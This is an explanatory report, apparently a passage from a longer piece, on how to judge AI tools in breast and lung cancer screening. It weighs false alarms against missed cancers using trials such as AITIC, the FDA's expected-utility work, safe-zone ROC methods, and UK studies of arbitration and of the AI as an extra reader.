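The recall rate is the same in both cases. Specificity rises in both, correctly reflecting the drop in false alarms. Positive predictive value also rises in both, even though the service in the last column misses ten more cancers. Any of these figures could reassure a manager who did not also look at sensitivity or interval cancers.

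Specificity is the most direct measure of how many women have a false alarm. Positive predictive value can stay the same while false alarms increase, if detections rise in proportion. The benign biopsy rate, the number of women per 1,000 screened who have a biopsy that finds no cancer, is the best guide to physical harm. It leaves out women who had only imaging, who account for most false alarms, and women told to come back in six months, who were the least likely to return in the US study.

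A service could show most of the harm by reporting false alarms per 1,000 women screened, grouped by what followed: extra images only, repeat imaging after some months, a needle biopsy or surgery.

### The AITIC trial

The Spanish AITIC trial shows how differently the same change can affect these figures. The researchers compared an AI strategy with ordinary double reading in the same 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, AI cleared low-risk examinations (Transpara scores of 1 to 7 out of 10) by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main results of the paper, which was published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The numbers of recalls and false alarms below are calculated from the cancers found and the positive predictive values.

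| | Double reading | AI strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancer detection rate | 6.3 per 1,000 | 7.3 per 1,000 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Women recalled | about 1,501 | about 1,723 |
| False alarms | about 1,303 | about 1,495 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.19% | 13.23% |

In the trial, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose by 15.2%, but the recall rate also rose by 14.8%. Cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6% for the rise in recall. The whole interval lies above the 5% non-inferiority margin, so the recall rate was clearly worse by the trial's own standard. AuntMinnie mistakenly reported that the recall rate was non-inferior.

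The AI strategy caused about 192 more false alarms and found 30 more cancers, or 6.4 false alarms for each extra cancer. Ordinary double reading caused a similar number, 6.6, for each cancer it found, so positive predictive value barely changed even though false alarms rose by about 15%. If Spanish clinics investigated these women as Dutch clinics did, then for each extra cancer, four or five women would have needless imaging and about two would have a needless biopsy.

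The share of screens that ended in a false alarm rose from 4.2% to 4.8%. This difference grows over a lifetime of screening. Assuming the same risk each time, a woman's chance of at least one false alarm in ten screens would rise from about 35% to 39%.

Anyone who accepts the existing number of false alarms per cancer in Córdoba has little reason to reject the AI strategy for its false alarms alone, as long as the extra cancers it finds are equally worth finding. That is uncertain, because the strategy found 10% more invasive cancers but 35% more cancers in situ, and a higher proportion of its invasive cancers were grade 1, the least abnormal. If a third of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, there would be 9.6 false alarms for each extra cancer worth finding.

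The result also depended on the type of mammogram. Almost all of the rise in recalls came from the 17,333 women who had digital mammography, where the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and detection by 1.6 per 1,000. Among the 13,968 women who had tomosynthesis, recall and detection rates were stable and workload still fell by 65.5%. In MASAI, detection rose without any loss of specificity, so using AI does not necessarily cause extra false alarms.

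The stable tomosynthesis figures do not show the risk that the software will clear a cancer without a human reading. Across the whole trial, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, and double reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. The software had cleared 11 of those 24 without a human reading, and 9 of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations. The like-for-like comparison is 24 against 54, but ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 with 54 to argue that radiologists miss more without AI. The AI strategy missed at least 24 cancers, because any that both strategies missed would only surface later. The company notes that neither its US clearance nor its CE certificate covers use without a human reader.

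### Needless follow-up scans in lung screening

In lung screening, the evidence so far suggests that AI causes far more false alarms for each extra cancer it finds. Radiologists check computed tomography (CT) scans for nodules, small spots that are common and usually harmless. When a nodule is neither clearly harmless nor clearly suspicious, they usually order another scan some months later to see whether it has grown. In NELSON, a large Dutch and Belgian trial, 9.2% of scans led to a repeat scan after three months.

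*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of six AI products, covering 19,770 people. For malignant nodules, readers using AI had a sensitivity 3 to 15 percentage points higher than readers without it, and a specificity 6 to 8 points lower. They also tended to put nodules in higher risk categories, which call for closer follow-up.

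The reviewers estimated the effect on a million people, 5,000 of whom have lung cancer. AI would help find 150 to 750 more cancers but would also put 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer under needless CT surveillance. That is 80 to 530 people for each extra cancer found, compared with about 6 false alarms in AITIC. A repeat scan is less unpleasant than a biopsy, but it means more radiation and months of waiting.

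These estimates are rough because Geppert and colleagues judged all 11 studies to be at high risk of bias. In eight, readers assessed collections of old scans, and six used test sets enriched with nodules.

*Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, a later study, also found many extra alarms, this time from the software's own classifications. It compared AI with expert radiologists on 779 scans. The experts called 147 scans positive (19%) and the AI called 272 positive (35%). The AI's published positive predictive value of 50% is the share of its positive scans that the experts also called positive, whether or not the person had cancer. Only nine people in the programme had lung cancer, so even if the AI flagged all nine, at most 3.3% of its positive scans came from someone with the disease.

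## Why can a model with a higher AUC be less safe?

Missed cancers and false alarms harm different women in different ways, so it is hard to choose between a tool that misses fewer cancers and one that raises fewer false alarms. Developers often avoid the choice by reporting the AUC, the chance that the model gives a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without it. AUC averages a model's sensitivity over all false positive rates, but a screening service uses only one or two thresholds.

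### What AUC averages over

English services recall about 4% of women, so a model that decides whom to recall has to perform well at the far left of the ROC curve. Suppose two models have ROC curves that start at zero and run in straight lines through these points:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity of model X | Sensitivity of model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 60% | 70% |
| 30% | 95% | 80% |
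| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **AUC** | **0.90** | **0.84** |

At a false positive rate of 4%, X finds 48 of the 80 cancers among 10,000 women and Y finds 56, with the same number of false alarms. X has the higher AUC because it does better at false positive rates around 30%, where a service would recall nearly 3,000 healthy women. The usable range, from 0% to 4%, has little effect on AUC because it can add at most 0.04 to either model's total.

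X would be the better model if the AI only cleared examinations that nobody then read, and radiologists read the rest. A false positive rate of 30% is quite acceptable for that job, and at that rate X would miss 5% of the cancers and Y would miss 20%. Analysts can compute a partial AUC over the range of false positive rates that suits the job. This helps, but it still averages over several thresholds.

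AUC also doesn't account for how much each type of error matters. The ROC curve is the same whether a missed cancer is as bad as 10 false alarms or 200, but the best threshold depends on that ratio. When two models' curves cross, which model is better also depends on it.

### Safe zones and the grey zone

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, compared two commercial, FDA-cleared mammography tools on the same 1,000 screening mammograms. Tool 1 had a higher AUC than tool 2 (0.928 versus 0.882), but it could clear only 167 examinations (16.7%) without missing a cancer, while tool 2 could clear 290 (29.0%).

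Their method, the safety-aware ROC curve, sorts examinations into three zones:

1. Clinicians choose the lowest acceptable negative predictive value for examinations that the AI clears, and the lowest acceptable positive predictive value for those it flags.
2. The software tries every score in the data as a cut-off.
3. The highest cut-off that meets the negative target marks the top of the "rule-out safe zone". The AI may clear everything below it.
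4. The lowest cut-off that meets the positive target marks the bottom of the "rule-in safe zone". The AI may flag everything from there up.
5. Everything in between is the "grey zone", which a radiologist must read.

In the earlier AUC example, the three women with cancer scored 9, 7 and 4, and the four without scored 8, 3, 2 and 1. If both targets are 100%, the AI can clear the women who scored 1, 2 and 3 and flag the one who scored 9, which leaves three in the grey zone. Another model might give the women with cancer 9, 8 and 3, and the others 5, 4, 2 and 1. Its AUC is also 0.83 and its grey zone also holds three women, but it can clear only two and flag two, so it is less useful than the first model for clearing examinations and more useful for flagging them.

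Kim and colleagues also calculate a grey zone area by multiplying the share of cancer-free women whom the AI cannot clear by the share of women with cancer whom it cannot safely flag. In a simulation with both targets at 100%, two models with the same AUC of 0.960 had grey zone areas of 0.709 and 0.344. Scores for women with and without cancer overlapped much more in the first model.

The paper's targets need to be applied carefully in real screening. One of its sample policies, meant for high-volume screening, requires a negative predictive value of at least 99%. That is hard to achieve in the study's test set, where 40% of women had cancer. In ordinary screening, cancer is rare enough that the AI could meet the target by clearing everyone.

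### Is the second tool really safer?

Finding no cancer among 290 cleared examinations still leaves an upper 95% confidence limit of about 1 in 100 on the cancer rate, which is higher than the rate among all women who attend ordinary screening. For n cancer-free cleared cases, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such cases.

Even this limit holds only if the cut-off was fixed before anyone looked at the cases. Kim and colleagues chose their cut-offs using the same 1,000 examinations on which they reported their results. With a target of 100%, the rule-out zone ends below the lowest-scoring cancer, so it cannot contain any cancers. A model that scored women at random would also have missed no cancers, although its rule-out zone would probably be tiny.

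The size of each tool's zone therefore depends on a single cancer out of 400. Tool 1 may rank the other 399 better and still perform worse because it gave this one a very low score. At targets below 95%, tool 1 left fewer examinations in the grey zone. A larger sample would shrink both zones or leave them unchanged, because each additional cancer can only lower the cut-off or leave it where it is.

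The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 150 for the difference of 123 cleared cases, but this interval understates the uncertainty. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same examinations, so no sample could include a cancer that scored lower than the lowest one in the original data. They acknowledge that cut-offs near 100% rest on very few cases and that this method may not fully capture their instability.

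Tool 2 looks safer at the cancer rate found in ordinary screening. The limit of 1 in 100 applies to a population in which 40% of women have cancer, about 50 times the ordinary rate. If the cut-off is the lowest of 400 cancer scores, at most 0.75% of future cancers should score below it, again with 95% confidence. Among 10,000 women in ordinary screening, 80 would have cancer. Tool 2 would clear about 4,800 women and miss at most 0.6 of the 80 cancers, so at most 1 in 8,000 of the women cleared would have cancer. This holds only if the 400 cancers are typical of those in a screened population, including the faint ones that readers miss, and if healthy women's mammograms score like the 600 in the study.

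The study is good evidence that ranking two tools by AUC can give a different order from ranking them by how many examinations they can clear, but it doesn't show which of these two tools is safer. To find out, researchers would have to fix both cut-offs, run the tools on new examinations from ordinary screening, and count the cancers among the examinations each one cleared.

### Net benefit: how many false alarms is a cancer worth?

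Safe zones set a limit on one kind of error at a time. Net benefit weighs the two kinds against each other:

Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of people tested, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of cancer at which a person would agree to further tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a missed cancer is treated as (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm.

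Suppose that per 10,000 women, tool A finds 60 cancers with 340 false alarms, and tool B finds 64 cancers with 640 false alarms. B finds 4 more cancers but raises 300 more false alarms, so it is better only if finding one more cancer outweighs 75 more false alarms. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 women, in units of one cancer found.

| False alarms that one cancer is worth | Threshold probability | Tool A | Tool B |
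| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 5% | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| 66 | 1.5% | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| 75 | 1.3% | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| 111 | 0.9% | 56.9 | 58.2 |
| 162 | 0.6% | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| 227 | 0.4% | 58.5 | 61.2 |

A and B could be the same model at two thresholds. Their AUC would then be identical and no help in choosing between them.

### Where an exchange rate can come from

One approach is to infer the rate from radiologists' existing decisions. *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography* (Abbey, Eckstein and Boone, 2013) applied it to a large US trial. A radiologist who recalled slightly more readily would find a few more cancers and raise many more false alarms. If radiologists already use the best threshold, the ratio of extra false alarms to extra cancers at that threshold shows how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer. The paper's estimate was 162. This figure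 applies to the last cancer found, so it is far above the average, which is fewer than 6 false alarms per cancer for tool A.

Abbey and colleagues got estimates from 66 to 227 under other reasonable assumptions. As the table shows, A is better at one end of that range and B at the other. The approach also assumes that current practice is right, which is awkward if the purpose is to find out whether a new tool would improve on it. American radiologists may recall women partly to avoid being sued, and the estimate would count that as concern for the patient.

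Another approach is to add up the harm each tool causes. A 2011 conference abstract, *Expected Utility Model Used to Compare the Value of Screening Versus Diagnostic Mammography*, put the loss from a false alarm at ten days of life and the loss from a missed cancer at 2.52 years, about 92 times as much. Finding the cancer recovers only part of the 2.52 years, because treatment does not always work. With these figures, tool B would cause less total harm than tool A only if detection and treatment recovered at least 82% of the loss.

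Health economists do something similar with quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how well they live. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* used a computer model to estimate that AI reading alone would miss 85 cancers instead of 144 but cause 4,097 false alarms. AI reading alone produced the most quality-adjusted life years of any strategy in the model, but AI that assisted human readers had the better economic profile.

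An exchange rate is especially useful for AI that clears examinations without a human reading them. Researchers usually test such AI on old mammograms and keep the radiologists' original decisions for those it doesn't clear. Clearing can then only remove recalls, so sensitivity cannot rise and specificity cannot fall. Fan, Thompson and colleagues from the FDA used exchange rates in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) to decide whether the gain in specificity was worth the loss in sensitivity.

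In an American study, AI cleared 19.3% of mammograms. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%, which meant about 200 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed. That is slightly better than the exchange rate used for this study, which requires 162, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

Fan and colleagues estimated a rate of 111 false alarms to one cancer for European double reading and applied it to the Norwegian study of strategies for AI in screen-reading. Clearing half of the examinations would have lost about 3 cancers per 10,000 and avoided about 107 false alarms, or 36 for each cancer lost. Clearing 70% would have lost 8 of every 61 cancers and avoided 24 false alarms for each cancer lost. At a rate of 111, both are clearly worse than double reading. Fan and colleagues describe the overall loss at 70% as "only around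 10%" and suggest that a large saving in reading time might make up for it, but a screening programme might well disagree because 8 of every 61 cancers would be lost.

### Who should set the rate?

Some researchers prefer not to set a rate. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, argues that the gains and losses that net benefit depends on are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) add in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that such values may be hard to justify on economic or ethical grounds.

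A single rate also gives every cancer equal weight. If one of the four extra cancers that tool B finds is overdiagnosed, B causes 100 false alarms for each cancer worth finding.

These are good reasons to distrust any particular exchange rate between missed cancers and false alarms, but every threshold implies one, even if the screening service doesn't state it. According to *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, most existing software for cancer screening aims for roughly equal rates of false positives and false negatives. Equal rates aren't neutral, because few of the women screened have cancer. If both rates are 10% and 80 women in 10,000 have cancer, the software misses 8 cancers and raises 992 false alarms, or 124 for each cancer missed.

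When Kim and colleagues gave their software a policy that treated any missed cancer as unacceptable, the best strategy was to clear nobody.

Women who attend screening have the most direct interest in the rate. Those interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, put finding cancers ahead of reducing false alarms. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, 50 women in discussion groups wanted clear responsibility for decisions and the ability to contest them. Neither result gives a number. A woman can decide whether to have a biopsy, but she can't choose the AI's threshold, because one setting applies to everyone who attends.

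The body that runs the screening programme is probably best placed to set the rate, because it is responsible for both kinds of harm, can consult women and, unlike a developer, has no product to sell. It should publish a range of rates before it sees any results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* argues for showing a range, since a single threshold would represent only one preference. The exact rate doesn't matter if one tool is better across the whole range, but if the order changes within it, as with A and B, the programme's choice depends on a value judgement.

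### Counting cancers among cleared examinations

Bernstein and colleagues avoid exchange rates by counting what a service would lose and gain at each threshold. They used 114,229 American mammograms, including 864 from women diagnosed with cancer within a year, and scored them with Mirai, an open-source model. The cancer rate of 0.76% is close to that of ordinary screening. They start from the false omission rate, the share of cleared examinations that have cancer, and refine it in two steps:

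- The **gross** rate counts every cancer that the AI clears.
- The **net** rate leaves out cancers that the radiologists had also missed, since clearing those examinations changes nothing.
- The **adjusted** rate also subtracts cancers that radiologists might newly find in the remaining examinations, if they read better with fewer normal images in the pile.

| | Cut-off 0.02 | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
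| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations cleared | 11,287 (10%) | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 3 | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, recalled by radiologists | 2 | 30 | 141 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| False alarms avoided | 593 | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| False alarms avoided per recalled cancer lost | about 300 | 81 | 41 |
| Cancers that radiologists missed among the rest | 147 | 129 | 66 |

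The cut-off of 0.20 maximises sensitivity plus specificity, a common way to choose a threshold. It gives a negative predictive value of 99.7% but misses a quarter of the cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as 162 false alarms, the American trade-off, only the most cautious of the three cut-offs would be worth using, and that result is based on two missed cancers.

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that clearing 36% of examinations at a cut-off of 0.05 would cause no additional missed cancers overall. This assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the 129 cancers they had previously missed among the remaining examinations. That would be 39 cancers, more than the 30 lost by clearing examinations. The researchers chose 30% as an illustration and say the true figure is unknown. If radiologists found less than 23%, the service would miss more cancers than before. At a cut-off of 0.20,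 even finding all 66 previously missed cancers among the remaining examinations would not make up for the 141 lost.

The size of this study matters more than whether the AI missed any cancers. With 49 cancers among 41,127 cleared examinations, the upper 95% limit on the cancer rate is about 1 in 660, much tighter than the 1 in 100 from 290 cleared cases with no cancer. The limit covers only cancers diagnosed within 12 months at one institution, so longer follow-up would add more cancers to the count.

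### Training a model to clear examinations

Developers normally choose a model's threshold after training it. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) builds the threshold into the training. After each round of training, the software scores a set of mammograms kept apart from the training images. It then finds the highest threshold at which the cancer rate among cleared images is below 1%, with 95% confidence. In the next round, it penalises the model for every cancer image that scores below this threshold or only slightly above it. This repeats for 20 rounds, and the threshold moves as the model changes.

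The researchers then used a fifth of the cases to set a final cut-off, aiming to keep at least 98% of cancers for human reading, and tested it once on the other four fifths. The comparison of the two commercial tools did not use separate cases for setting and testing. The researchers used a screening collection from Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, and a larger one published by the RSNA. The numbers of cleared cancers given below are calculated from the published rates and limits.

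| | Newfoundland and Labrador | RSNA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test cases | 4,797 | 9,530 |
| With cancer | 119 | 389 |
| Share cleared | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| Cancers among cleared cases | 1 of 947 | 6 of 1,364 |
| Upper 99% limit on the cancer rate among them | 0.70% | 1.06% |
| Share cleared after ordinary training | Missed the 98% target | 7.0% |

On the RSNA cases, this model had the lowest AUC of the five versions tested (0.714, against 0.722 to 0.728 for the others), but it cleared the most cases and had the lowest limit on the cancer rate. The gap in AUC could be due to chance. All five versions were also weak compared with commercial tools, so the experiment is better evidence about the training method than about how many examinations a service could clear.

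The limits are valid only if each case is independent, the cut-off stays fixed during the test, and future patients resemble the test cases. To keep cases independent, Shafie and colleagues count examinations rather than single images. When the researchers moved the RSNA-trained model to the Canadian collection, they reset the cut-off on local cases, and the model then cleared 13.0%. Those local cases included only about 30 cancers. Missing one would have broken the 98% target, so the cut-off again depended on the single lowest-scoring cancer.

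A limit of 0.70% or 1.06% would also give little reassurance in ordinary screening, where about 0.8% of all women have cancer. Cancer was several times more common in both collections, so the true rate among women cleared in ordinary screening would probably be lower. The limit is an average, so the rate could be higher in some groups, such as women with very dense breasts.

### Which cancers the AI and the radiologist agree on

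When AI clears some examinations and a radiologist reads only the rest, a woman is recalled only if both flag her. Suppose the radiologist alone would flag 80 of 100 cancers, and the AI passes on 90 and clears 10. The AI's sensitivity is 90%, but the number of cancers the service finds depends on which 10 the AI clears. The service still finds 80 if the radiologist would have missed all 10, but only 70 if the radiologist would have flagged them all.

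Agreement between the AI and the radiologist is unhelpful for healthy women, because it preserves the radiologist's false alarms. If the radiologist would raise 100 false alarms among 1,000 healthy women and the AI keeps 500 of them for the radiologist to read, anywhere from none to all of the 100 false alarms could remain, depending on which women the AI keeps.

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, proved a general version of this for several standard statistical models. They fixed the AI's cut-off and varied the radiologist's threshold to draw the ROC curve of the two combined. When the AI removes recalls, the area under the usable part of this curve grows as the AI's and radiologist's scores become more closely correlated for women with cancer, and shrinks as they become more closely correlated for women without. Both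 effects reverse when the AI adds recalls. This fits the earlier example of AI as a second reader, where the better model was the one that found cancers the first reader missed. A model with the same AUC in both jobs may therefore be good at one and poor at the other.

The theory was tested on three sets of mammograms. In a Swedish set, the AI had a higher AUC than the radiologists (0.91 against 0.85), and the correlation was 0.67 for women with cancer and 0.07 for women without it. Letting the AI clear about half of the cancer-free examinations raised specificity by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on breast density, and lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 points.

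In an American set, the AI had a lower AUC than the radiologist (0.79 against 0.85), and the correlation for cancers was only 0.40. Clearing half of the cancer-free images raised specificity from 76.8% to 88.2% but cut sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7%. Even so, the modelled combination of AI and radiologist did better than the radiologist alone at the strictest AI cut-off, for false positive rates up to about 15%.

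The American and Swedish sets recorded only one operating point for the radiologists, so Mastrianni and colleagues had to assume that the rest of the radiologists' ROC curve had the same general shape as the AI's. Their before-and-after figures also assume that radiologists would recall exactly the same women once the AI had removed the easy examinations. Mastrianni and colleagues call this unlikely, because radiologists change their thresholds when cancer becomes more common among the images they read.

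## What happens to the AI's figures when people act on its output?

Once a clinic uses AI, arbitrators can overrule it, and readers who see its output may search the images differently. Readers and AI also tend to miss the same cancers, so together they find fewer cancers than their separate sensitivities suggest.

### Adding a reader and an AI together

Suppose a reader flags 70 of every 100 cancers and an AI flags 75. If their errors were independent, the AI would miss a quarter of the 30 cancers the reader misses, or 7.5, and together they would flag 92.5. If they both miss the same 17.5 cancers, together they flag 82.5.

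| Per 100 cancers | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by both | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| Flagged by the reader only | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Flagged by the AI only | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Flagged by neither | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| **Flagged by at least one** | **92.5** | **82.5** |
| **Recalled if arbitrators uphold 60% of disagreements** | **76.5** | **74.5** |

The last row adds the cancers flagged by both to 60% of those flagged by only one. When the errors overlap, the pathway recalls 74.5% of cancers, slightly fewer than the AI flags alone. To match the AI in that case, arbitrators would have to recall 62.5% of the cancers flagged by only one.

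Arbitration can still be worthwhile because it also removes false alarms. Suppose the reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, the AI wrongly flags 6%, and 1% are flagged by both. Together they flag 10%. If arbitrators dismiss three quarters of the disagreements, the service recalls 3.25% of healthy women, compared with 6% if it recalled everyone the AI flagged. It misses an extra half a cancer per 100, but has nearly half as many false alarms.

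Errors overlap mainly because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose 60 of the 100 cancers are easy to see, and the reader and the AI each find 57 of them. Of the 40 hard ones, the reader finds 13 and the AI finds 18, so their totals are still 70 and 75. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they will miss about 15 of the same cancers, nearly all of them hard ones. That is twice as many as the simple calculation predicts.

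In the London data, the AI and first readers flagged many of the same cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI flagged 61% of all cancers diagnosed over 39 months at the two centres that Warren and colleagues studied. First readers across the five services in that report flagged 43.7%. If their errors were independent, an AI and a first reader at these levels would together flag about 78%. Warren and colleagues measured 65.4%, so the first reader added only about 4 percentage points to what the AI had flagged.

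Pairs of human readers disagree too. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that, in a programme with independent double reading, one of the two radiologists had judged the examination normal for 23% of the cancers that screening found. Women whom the radiologists cleared after discussion were also more likely to develop cancer later than women whose examinations both had judged normal.

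### Google's AI before and after arbitration

The five-service study, published in March 2026, ran Google's AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women. It compared the AI alone with the first human reader:

| | AI | First reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |

The cancer detection rates in the abstract compare two readers before arbitration, and no woman was recalled because of the AI. The abstract's wording, that the rate "increased from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000 women", reads like the effect of introducing AI. The AI flagged about five more healthy women for each extra cancer. Some of the cancers it flagged were diagnosed only at the next screen three years later, and further tests might not have found them when the AI flagged them.

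The AI flagged 25.0% of the later interval cancers. At the two centres where specialists had marked each cancer's position, the AI marked the right spot in 58.1% of the cancers it flagged. If that share holds elsewhere, the AI correctly located about 15% of interval cancers. Google's blog post *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* reports only the 25% figure.

The study also estimated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader. A human paired with the AI flagged 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had flagged. The researchers classed 93% of the gains as higher-risk, but their definition includes every invasive cancer, even slow-growing ones. They estimated that detection would rise by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the service's arbitration rules.

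Those rises appear to be based on cancers counted before arbitrators ruled on them. In the companion study, most of the gain disappeared after arbitration. The counts below are calculated from Warren and colleagues' published percentages.

| When the cancer was diagnosed | Two humans: flagged by either | Two humans: after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged by either | Human and AI: after arbitration |
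| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Using AI increased the number of cancers detected by 70 (17%) before arbitration but by 9 (under 3%) after it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. For interval cancers, the gain was 4 among more than 45,000 women.

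The study passed its main test, which required sensitivity and specificity to each be no more than 5 percentage points worse with AI. That limit is very loose for specificity. About 3.5% of healthy women had a false alarm with two human readers, so the study would have passed even if AI had more than doubled the false alarms. With AI, false alarms fell slightly. Warren and colleagues suggest using different margins for the two measures in future.

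### Why arbitrators overruled correct flags

In 93 cases, the AI flagged a woman who had cancer or was later diagnosed with it, and the arbitrators decided against recalling her. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen.

"Correct" is generous for many of the 93. Specialists had recorded the cancer's position in 84 of them:

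- In 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other area.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had marked only one.
- In 36, it had marked the wrong place.

In any of those 36 cases, an arbitrator who dismissed a harmless shadow was right about the shadow. In the other 48, the AI had marked a cancer, but the arbitrators were not persuaded. These 48 flags are the real opportunity for earlier diagnosis.

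Earlier mammograms seem to have influenced the arbitrators. They had older images for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. A shadow that has not changed in three years is less worrying, and this AI doesn't compare images over time. The five-service results fit this explanation. At first screens, when there are no older images, the AI flagged 7.1% of women and the first reader flagged 11.8%. The AI also found slightly more cancers at these screens. At later screens, the AI flagged more women than the human readers.

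The AI also gave the arbitrators little useful information. It drew boxes around suspicious areas but did not display a score for them, and the 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, about ten times the usual number. By the end, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. More than half said it flagged too many calcifications, which are small, often harmless calcium deposits.

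The arbitrators had a hard job, because 93% of the cases they read were cancer-free. They overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, avoiding about 25 false alarms for each correct flag lost. That seems too few, given that FDA researchers treated one cancer as equivalent to 111 or 162 false alarms. But upholding all the overruled flags would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, and further tests would not have found every cancer. If tests would have found only the 48 cancers that the AI had located, the arbitrators avoided about 48 false alarms for each cancer missed. This is still well below either of the researchers' figures, so a service with room in its assessment clinics might want its arbitrators to uphold more of the AI's flags.

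### The AI as an extra reader in Aberdeen and Derby

In 2023 and 2024, two British services had people review examinations that the AI had flagged but the human readers had not recalled, and got very different results.

| | Grampian (Aberdeen) | Derby and Burton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations | 10,889 | 9,547 |
| Cancers found by ordinary double reading | 106 | 91 |
| Flagged by the AI only | 1,345 | 1,135 |
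| Recalled after review | 55 | 1 |
| Extra cancers | 11 | 0 |

The Grampian evaluation, GEMINI, used Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that 7 of the 11 extra cancers were invasive and 3 of the other 4 were high-grade cancer in situ. Readers had already discussed and dismissed 4 of the 11 cases at arbitration before the AI flagged them for another review. Readers spent half a minute or less on 63% of reviews. The most common reason for dismissing a flag was again that nothing had changed since the last mammogram.

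GEMINI's headline result combines these live reviews with a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. Together, the live reviews and the simulated replacement would have raised detection by 10.4% and reduced human readings by 31% if one person reviewed each flag, or by 19% if three did. The recall rate would have stayed almost the same. The live reviews alone raised recalls by 11.3% and reading work by 6%. Nobody tested whether first readers would be more careful or less careful if they knew that no second person would look.

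In Derby, the one woman recalled turned out to be healthy. The radiologists concluded that the software was "not safe to be used in clinical practice", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. The software flagged 13.6% of women, while the human readers recalled 3.2%. It also missed 8 of the 91 cancers the readers found. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* attributes the high number of flags partly to the lack of comparison with earlier mammograms.

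Chance cannot explain the gap between the two services. At Grampian's rate, Derby's 1,135 flags would have led to the detection of about 9 extra cancers, and the probability of finding none would be about 1 in 10,000. Derby's software or its threshold may have been worse. Its reviewers were certainly more reluctant to recall women, recalling 1 of the 1,135 flagged, compared with 1 in 24 at Grampian. With so few recalls, they would have found almost no cancers however good the flags were.

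It is too early to call Derby's other 1,134 flags false. In the five-service study, the published rates imply that about 4% of women whom the AI flagged but who were not diagnosed at that screen had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months, compared with about 1% of all women not diagnosed at that screen. Derby's flags may prove less accurate, and it is also uncertain how many of Grampian's dismissed flags were false. Both services need three years of interval cancer records to find out. An earlier evaluation, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, reported 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, most of them invasive, which is closer to Grampian's result.

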